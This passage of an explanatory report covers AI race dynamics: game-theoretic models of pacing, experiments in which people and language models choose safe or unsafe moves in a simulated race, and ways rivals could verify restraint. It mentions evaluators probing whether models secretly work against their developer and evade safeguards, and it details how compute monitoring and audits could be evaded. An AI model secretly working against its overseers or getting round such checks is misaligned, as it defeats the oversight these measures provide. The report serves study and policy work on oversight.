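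Real releases fall short of full openness in Gan's sense. If a company publishes its findings six months late or keeps some research private, it has a head start, and part of the contest returns. Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal everything its developer learned in making it, so today's open-weight models are also far from fully open. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals who would use the findings. The catastrophe it considers is a loss of control over AI, so it doesn't count the harm that attackers could do with published research.

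Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with the President on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so in the model each company still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

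The accord could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety work. If every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The companies would offset part of the reduction by raising their research share to 75 percent, the most they could then spend. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the probability would be about 4 percent.

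More productive safety research has a similar effect. If it yielded 25 percent more knowledge and companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But racing companies would speed up, and the risk would end at 66 percent. Across the higher productivity levels that Gan tests, speeding up cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. In the earlier example of a developer that chose its own speed, it cancelled the whole gain.

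### Where Gan's calibration breaks down

Gan's method requires a contest strength at which companies choose to spend 50 percent on research, but for some plausible inputs none exists.

One such case is a takeoff of less than about 13 months. Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed at 75 percent whatever the takeoff's length, so a shorter takeoff carries more risk per month. Going faster then has a safety benefit, because the companies are exposed to that risk for less time. With an 18-month takeoff, a month's delay lowers the risk by 10.8 percent through extra safety knowledge and raises it by 2.6 percent through longer exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, the figures are 11.0 and 6.4 percent, so a month's delay is much less valuable.

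In the nine-month case, if a company's rivals spend 50 percent on research, the worst choice for that company is to do the same. It would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as possible. Companies can still race in a fast takeoff. If Gan keeps the contest as strong as in the main example, they spend 95 percent on research and finish in seven months.

The method also fails when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. The danger is then so small that companies would spend more than 50 percent on research even without a prize for speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that report median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent. The probability at full speed should be higher, since those estimates aren't for a full-speed takeoff, but someone who believes them has little reason to rely on Gan's split between the prize and the shared hazard.

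The fit also fails if either of two other inputs is too high. The first is the risk that remains after a 12-month pause at the start, which Gan sets at 40 percent and which can't exceed about 49 percent. The second is the share of the danger that comes from having powerful models in use rather than from training new ones. Gan sets it at half, and the fit fails above about 79 percent. Raising either input makes delay less valuable. If safety research is only half as productive as in the main example, Gan finds no equilibrium in which all the companies choose the same share.

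The results hold up better when takeoff is slower. If takeoff takes 36 months at full speed, a common rule extends it to 84 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent.

### A race that danger doesn't slow

A larger shared disaster makes Fudenberg and Koh's firms more cautious. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two players each decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy ends the game. The AGI is worth V, deploying it costs I, and it is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both players lose D. In a contest where the winner takes everything, the player that deploys gets

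πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other gets

−(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100. A player would rather lead than follow once V passes 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only once V passes 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If V is 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each hurries to be the leader. If D rises to 1,000, the players still deploy at 12.5, but the region extends to 262.5.

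Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country can preserve the peace by not attacking. Holding back from deploying AGI doesn't protect a player in this way, because its rival may deploy instead.

Each player has even more reason to deploy if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose each believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Each then believes that leading would reduce the expected loss from disaster by 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. Each would deploy even if V were close to zero, and a larger D would make them more eager. Developers who each carry on because they trust themselves more than their rivals have the same problem.

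The cancellation holds only if each player assumes the rival will deploy. Tan also assumes that safety improves with research time, and under Tan's formula, doubling the time would cut the chance of failure from 20 to 4 percent. If both players waited that long, the expected loss from disaster would fall from 20 to 4, and they would gain more from waiting the larger D was. Tan's result therefore describes a race in which neither player believes the other will wait, and it doesn't show that an agreement to wait would be worthless.

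As remedies, Tan proposes making developers legally liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize. In the numerical example, if the follower received 40 percent of the prize, the players would deploy only once V passed 62.5. The leader's expected payoff becomes positive at that same value, so the suicide region would disappear.

Both remedies need someone to enforce them. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary alternative. A matchmaker would help developers share computing power, data and research, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. The deals would speed up the race, so the fee would have to match the extra expected damage. Kapelko proves that the suicide region eventually closes if the alignment research doesn't also improve capabilities. If too much of the research does improve capabilities,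 more deals make things worse. Keeping alignment research from improving capabilities would be hard, since reinforcement learning from human feedback improved both safety and products. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the region closes before somebody deploys.

### What the models assume

| Model | Number of players | What they can see and do | Who loses in a disaster | How safety improves |
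|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number | They choose once, knowing all, some or none of the capabilities | Every team | A team gives up speed for it |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number | They choose once | Every firm | A firm spends resources on it |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two | They see each other's capability, at once or after a lag, and can respond | Both firms | At a fixed speed, whatever the firms do |
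| Gan | Two or more; three in the main example | They choose one research share for the whole period | Every company | With time, and faster if companies devote more computing power to it |
| Tan | Two | They choose when to deploy, which ends the game | Both players | With time before deployment |

Fudenberg and Koh's hopeful result is for two firms, which limits what it can show about today's industry. Each firm in that setting has only one rival to watch and punish. With five firms, a single firm that kept racing would take the frontier above the safety threshold, and the hazard would remain even if the other four held back.

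Formal models disagree about voluntary restraint in large part because they differ on whether players can respond to each other. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each company would gain by breaking it. But the companies in Gan's model fix their research share for the whole period, so none of them can punish cheating by speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh allow that punishment, and it sustains pacing when the hazard is high enough and cheating is detected soon enough. A pledge between companies that can't observe each other is closer to Gan's case.

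All five models assume that a disaster hurts every developer, but they differ on how much one developer's caution reduces the risk. In Tan's model, holding back doesn't reduce it if the rival deploys anyway. In Gan's, a company that waits alone provides its own share of the benefit of waiting together. In Fudenberg and Koh's, only the leader can reduce the risk. Developers in all five models ignore harm to the public, so a pace that suits every developer could still be too fast for everyone else.

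Conclusions about pacing may depend most on the assumption about how safety improves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at the same speed whether or not the firms slow down. If a slowdown freed staff and computers for safety research, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 while the firms paced, joint pacing would be worthwhile once the hazard reached 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent. Amodei argues that researchers need powerful models to learn how such models go wrong. If a slowdown therefore reduced g to 0.25, pacing would not be worthwhile until the hazard reached 3 percent a year.

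## Do people and AI models race in experiments?

In formal models, developers work out their best move and make it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do by pairing strangers online and asking each to run a company in a technology race.

In every round, both players choose a safe or an unsafe move at the same time. A safe move advances a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. After the fifth round and each later one, the race stops with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average and the players don't know which round will be the last. Whoever has gone further at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

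In each round, players also earn 1 point each if both move safely and 2 each if both move unsafely. If only one moves unsafely, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.

The drawback of unsafe moves is that the winner, or either player in a tie, may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. Its probability is

maximum risk × (unsafe moves / all moves).

Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who loses the race never suffers a setback, however many unsafe moves they made.

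### A race of nine rounds

Suppose one player always moves safely and the other always moves unsafely. After nine rounds, the safe player has advanced 9 steps and earned 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 points. The unsafe player has advanced 13.5 steps, earned 9 × 2.4 = 21.6 points and won the 100-point prize, for a total of 121.6. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, the unsafe player keeps that total 40 percent of the time, for an average of 48.6. Even at 90 percent, the average is 12.2, more than twice the safe player's 5.4.

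| Maximum risk | Each player, both always safe | Each player, both always unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones, so they have no reason to regret racing. At 60 and 90 percent, both would be much better off staying safe.

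But a player who always moves safely is easy to exploit, because half a step is enough to win. Even at 90 percent, a player who makes one unsafe move in nine against such a rival runs only a 10 percent risk of a setback and averages 99 points instead of 59. If the rival responds with one unsafe move, they tie and average 54 each, so the first player would have done better to stay safe. Safe play therefore depends on the threat of retaliation, as it does for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It also matters that the players don't know when the race will end, because nobody can retaliate against an unsafe move in the last round.

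### What people did

The main analysis covers the choices that 338 people made from the second round on. The 97 people who faced a maximum risk of 10 percent made the unsafe choice 64 percent of the time. The rate was 56 percent both for the 105 people who faced a maximum of 60 percent and for the 136 who faced a maximum of 90 percent.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but participants did not. The researchers added the 10 percent group after the first results surprised them. That group's higher rate is only just statistically significant in a direct comparison, and not significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. About 69 percent of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of participants in the 60 percent group, so part of the difference may come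 from who took part.

People's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice of gamble before the race, didn't predict how often they moved unsafely either. Everyone picked one of six gambles, from a certain payment to a risky one with a higher average payout.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. A player who has just moved safely might have a 50 percent chance of moving unsafely next if the rival also moved safely. If the rival moved unsafely instead, the main analysis puts that player's chance at about 65 percent. However, some pairs are more unsafe than others throughout, which can look like copying. An analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance accounts for this by giving each pair its own baseline. It puts the chance at about 57 percent, and the difference narrowly misses significance.

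The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just moved safely, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of moving unsafely by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just moved unsafely and their rival safely, the player was more likely to move unsafely again if they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests found nothing, and call them exploratory.

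The rules also give a player who is far behind a good reason to be unsafe, because losers can't suffer a setback. A real developer that cut corners to catch up could still cause a disaster, and its rivals could suffer too. In the formal models, this shared danger gives firms a reason to hold back together, but the experiment doesn't include it. Every player had a rival, so the results can't show whether people would have been safer without one.

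Players competed for a £2 prize, on top of a £2 fee for about 20 minutes. They were anonymous, couldn't talk or make agreements, and ran a single race. Executives have far more to lose, face the same rivals for years and have lawyers who calculate risks for them. People hardly responded when they became more likely to lose everything in an accident, which is the result most relevant to companies. It gives some reason to doubt proposals that rely on liability alone, although a company's lawyers would probably notice a rise in risk from 10 to 90 percent.

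### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven commercial language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). Five were small, cheap models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

Over the first five rounds, people moved unsafely 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Pham and colleagues also give figures for whole races at each risk level for the five smaller models, with 20 players in each cell:

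| Share of unsafe moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no clear response. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, moving unsafely almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. In the nine-round example, two identical players earn the most this way. At 10 percent risk, they earn 61.2 if they race and 59 if they don't. At 90 percent, they earn only 6.8 if they race and still earn 59 if they don't. The moves alone can't show whether the model calculated this or reacted to a bigger number.

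An evolutionary model of the game, in which higher-earning strategies spread, predicts 99 percent unsafe play at the lowest risk level, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. Neither people nor the five smaller AI models showed a drop anywhere near that large.

People and models can also behave differently even when their averages are similar. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but the rival's last move, which best predicted people's choices, barely predicted the model's. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was how far ahead or behind it was, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk.

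People also varied much more than most of the models. Pham and colleagues found 11 common patterns of play, and people showed all of them. About 13 percent of all players fitted none of the patterns, compared with 52 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. All of Claude Opus 5's races and 93 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into just two patterns. The comparison somewhat favours finding more variety among people, because it includes 340 people but only 60 sets of moves from each model, and running one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people. But if companies all took strategic advice from the same model, they might repeat one habit of play across the industry.

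The prompt can easily change that habit. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. How an AI adviser raced would therefore depend heavily on what its company told it.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that isn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the game as several different stories. Changing the story shifted Qwen's choices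 by up to 34 points when P meant safe, but made no difference when Q meant safe. Larger models probably understand the game better, but a model that picks the option labelled "safe" may be responding to the word rather than to the race.

### Races with three to five companies

Pham and colleagues extended the game to as many as five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. If k of N companies move safely in a round, let

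D = k + 1.5 × (N − k).

Each safe company then earns 4/D − 1 points in that round and each unsafe company earns 6/D. With two companies, these formulas give the same payoffs as before.

Cheating by making an unsafe move is more tempting when there are more companies. If five companies always move safely, each loses 0.2 points per round and gets a fifth of the prize, so each finishes nine rounds with 18.2 points. With two companies, each finishes with 59. If one of the five makes a single unsafe move and the rest stay safe, it averages about 90 points, even with a maximum risk of 90 percent. The gain from cheating once is therefore about 71 points with five companies and 40 with two.

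The models didn't respond consistently to the number of companies. GPT-5-nano moved unsafely 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were 84, 87 and 84 percent. These are far above the model's average of about 55 percent in the two-player game, but Pham and colleagues didn't run a matched two-player version, and the payoffs and prompt length changed along with the number of companies. With only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, small differences between the rates mean little.

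GPT-5-nano's play gave some support to the idea that falling behind makes players less careful. It moved unsafely 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described a more risk-loving executive, leaders were instead the least careful. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe moves are faster, so companies that make them most often tend to end up in front.

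None of these races put models from different developers against one another, and the simulated companies couldn't communicate. These experiments can show how a model behaves when someone puts it in a race, but they are poor evidence about how real rival companies or their executives would behave.

### Strategy exercises

Strategy exercises let people talk, bargain and change their plans. In Intelligence Rising, players play the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. The exercise began in 2018 as a free-form scenario and gained firmer rules a year later.

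*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games over four years. It reports that AI races were destabilising, and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. These findings are patterns the facilitators saw recur across games, so they don't include a rate of racing to compare with the 56 percent in the online experiment.

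The facilitators' judgement is useful because they watched many groups face the same problem, but they also ran the exercise and knew what it was meant to teach. The rules also affect how much players race. If a game rewards the first player to reach transformative AI, racing partly reflects its designers' assumptions about the world. Players lose nothing in real life if the game ends in catastrophe, and people who come to a workshop on the future of AI may worry about it more than most executives do.

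Politics strongly influenced the outcome. In March 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* quoted Gruetzemacher as saying that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". He thought safety could sometimes still get priority if governments treated it as part of national security. No version of the online game includes a government, so it can't capture the effect of politics.

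RAND has run larger exercises, but they don't test whether developers race. Girven counts 52 sessions over about a year, each built on one of nine crises involving AGI. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 hours in these two-hour sessions, which works out to about 13 or 14 people per session. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which the players formed a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a robot insurgency. Because the players were all on the same side and the crisis had already begun, such sessions can show how officials might handle a disaster, but not whether rival developers would have slowed down in time to prevent it.

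## Can rivals check each other's restraint?

Unlike players in the online race, frontier developers mostly can't see what a rival has just done and respond to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this makes restraint more fragile.

How hard a promise is to check depends on what the developer promised.

| Promise | What a checker needs to see | What remains hard to settle |
|---|---|---|
| A training run has not started | The jobs running on the developer's large groups of chips | Whether the developer had really planned to start sooner |
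| Computing power is not going to capability research | What all the chips are doing, and for which project | Whether a project serves safety, capability or both |
| A new model is not yet helping to build its successor | Records of who used the model and for what | Whether an exempt safety project also improved capabilities |
| A model meets a safety standard | The model, its training history and its test results | Whether the tests measure the danger |

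Anthropic's postponed training run shows how hard it is to check a rival's restraint. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day the run starts. The best public evidence of the postponement is Anthropic's October prospectus, in which the company told investors it had "recently" chosen to delay a new base model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a harsh critic, believes Anthropic postponed something.

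Someone with access to Anthropic's computers could confirm fairly easily that the run hasn't begun, because pretraining a frontier model occupies many chips for a long time. It is harder to confirm the original start date, because that depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. The only evidence would be plans written before the decision to delay, and those might have changed anyway for ordinary reasons.

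For the 14-day rule, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say whether anyone checks the 14 days or keeps a log of which jobs used the new model.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. They would check safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both a company's finished models and how it trains them. He cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors work inside large banks. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that a company can take this step without coordinating with competitors. But unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, embedded evaluators have only the access that the company grants.

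Anthropic announced its first embedded team on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share it when there is a strong enough reason. The team works apart from the rest of METR, so METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work.

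METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs permission to publish.

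OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The terms, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, are much narrower:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
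| **METR** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only; a broader study of monitoring still awaits agreement |
| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

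Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

thezvi welcomes these projects but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge of employee-like access. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, they can speak only to certain people, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. That last gap matters most for pacing. A rival could read all the resulting reports and still not know whether OpenAI was holding back.

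Only Anthropic and OpenAI have promised employee-like access. The outside auditors in the White House Accord could have much less. By early December, Anthropic had come closest to what Amodei described, with one team that had been in place for less than two months.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

The companies choose their own evaluators. According to an earlier Reuters story cited by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with Anthropic's talks said the company had since become more open.

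METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. AI companies give it free use of their models, including for its own research and engineering. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. It therefore doesn't need fees from developers, but it still depends on them for access to their models.

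The American Conservative objects to METR because it says a donor has ties to Anthropic. Even if the claim is accurate, such a donor has less influence over an evaluator than a paying client does. A public list of large donors and their ties would let readers judge the conflict.

Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria, as Clubic lists them, rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially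 or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but the joint business still gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

The size of Accenture's fee is unclear. The American Conservative reported a $1 billion payment, but Tom's Guide says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, which is planned spending rather than the price of an evaluation. If Tom's Guide is right, estimates of audit costs based on the $1 billion figure are far too high.

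Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if employees believe Balesni, evaluators will learn less from interviews even if he is wrong.

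### The gap between internal and released models

METR's report of 5 November shows what inside access can reveal. It came from a separate investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October, beginning before the embedded team started and overlapping with its early work. METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence came from models that the public couldn't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. By October, Model 2 had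 therefore existed for about three months, which is longer than the typical lead on Epoch's public index.

The estimated acceleration rose from 1.7 times, in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9 times when METR calculated it from benchmark scores that included newer, unreleased models. thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted by KSL). A rival that relied on public documents would have underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving.

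The estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

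Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so the public has to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Even people who distrust the first reason should take the second seriously, because a report meant to support pacing could defeat its own purpose if it explained how to speed up AI research. But the same reason could justify hiding almost anything important about capability research, and outsiders can't see whether Anthropic used it narrowly.

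More access also doesn't settle what a company's standard means. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. An evaluator and a company can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the company has kept a promise that depends on a phrase like that.

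### Monitoring computing power

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to check how developers use these chips. A checker has to confirm that declared work is what the developer says it is, and that no large-scale work goes undeclared in known or hidden data centres. "Large-scale" here means thousands of AI chips running for several months.

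Baker and colleagues had in mind states determined to conceal violations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also focused on states but noted that governments could use the same methods to regulate companies. Verifying a company's compliance should be easier, since a court can order the company to produce its records.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How mature it is |
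|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting by the developer** | Contradictions between the developer's claims and other evidence | Whatever the developer leaves out, unless something else reveals it | Usable now |
| **Inspection of data centres** | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | What the chips compute between visits; unknown sites | Usable now if developers or states grant access |
| **Security features in chips** | Traces of the models, data and code that a chip ran | Work on chips that lack secure features | Some features are common, but using them for verification poses unsolved problems |
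| **Network taps** | Differences between declared work and the data that chips exchange | Work on chips without taps | Some could fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| **Power meters and similar sensors** | Whether declared work adds up to the total work done | The purpose of the work | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis is unproven |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Secret projects and false records | Secrets that loyal staff keep | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they work |

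Sensors work a little like a financial audit. If a company has 100,000 chips, they can do 9 million chip-days of work in a 90-day quarter. If power readings suggest that they did, but the company's declared projects add up to only 8.7 million, then 300,000 chip-days are unaccounted for, enough to keep about 3,300 chips busy all quarter. But if the power readings could be wrong by 5 percent, or 450,000 chip-days, measurement error alone could explain the gap. The larger a company is, the more precise the sensors have to be to detect a project of a given size.

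A matching total doesn't prove that the descriptions are true, so the checker also has to test some of them. The developer saves its model at regular points during training and keeps records of the data and code. The checker then picks short stretches of the training at random, runs them again on trusted computers and compares the results. If the records were false for a tenth of the stretches and the checker could recognise a false record, 30 random tests would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). However, the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs, and researchers still need better tests for records designed to look genuine.

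Whistleblowing is more likely when more people know the secret. If 200 employees know about a forbidden training run and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that someone does is 87 percent. With 20 employees, it is 18 percent. Employees' decisions aren't really independent, because one well-publicised dismissal can frighten all of them at once.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but many of the devices have not been built or stress-tested. They expect that it will still be possible to get around the methods based on chips and external devices until research makes substantial progress. Their review is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because they think inspectors with enough physical access can often do the job of technology that doesn't exist yet.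 For companies that want to check one another in 2027, on-site inspectors are more realistic than new chips.

Monitoring computing power works better for checking some promises than others. It should be good at showing that a large training run hasn't started. It is much weaker for the 14-day rule, because a new model can suggest a better training method to a researcher while using very little computing power. A cap on research computing falls between the two. Sensors can measure the total, but someone has to look at the projects to decide which count as research. Embedded evaluators could do that, and chip monitoring could reveal any projects they hadn't been shown.

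### Comparing capability between companies

A shared limit on capability needs a measure that gives the same result at every company. OpenAI's proposed measure, log-perplexity, does not yet do that.

One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 800 for both. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a score of 0.80 if one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, and 0.89 if the other splits it into 900. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's graph, though neither model is better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this problem, since both models would score 0.20 if the passage had 4,000 characters.

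OpenAI's own models may not be fully comparable with one another either. thezvi mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for a change OpenAI made with GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but concedes that there is little test data.

Choosing which text to test models on is harder than counting its characters. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki explains that the published scores measure how well models predict OpenAI's internal code because the company relies on those scores most. A model trained on similar code has an advantage, whatever its general ability. Public text would be easier to share, but it may already be in the models' training data. Pachocki hopes that more openness will help companies find measures that transfer.

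In a comparison by Microsoft, its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). So two companies can use the same test if they cooperate. However, Microsoft's AI chief cautioned that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, PYMNTS reports.

Even a perfect comparison of base models would leave out later gains such as step-by-step reasoning, so two companies with equal scores could have very different products. Collections of benchmarks, such as Epoch's index, capture those gains. But METR used Anthropic's own version at Anthropic, and a rival would need its unreleased models tested on that same version before the two companies could compare rates of progress.

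### Confirming a fact without revealing the model

Developers can find out whether a rival is keeping a promise without learning its methods. An evaluator that reports only whether a company kept its promise reveals little else about the company, but competitors have to trust the evaluator, so its funding and freedom to publish matter a lot.

Technology could reduce the trust needed. Baker and colleagues discuss small clusters of computers that both sides can physically secure. To check a capability limit, the developer would load its model onto such a cluster and an evaluator would load a private test. The cluster would run the test, release only the score, and then erase the model and the test. This would keep the questions hidden from the developer and the model's parameters hidden from the evaluator. Baker and colleagues list building these clusters among the work still to do.

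The evaluator would also need to know that the tested model was the one in use. A cryptographic hash can help. This is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same fingerprint. If the fingerprint of the tested model matches that of the model on the company's servers, the two are the same, though the test itself could still have been a poor one.

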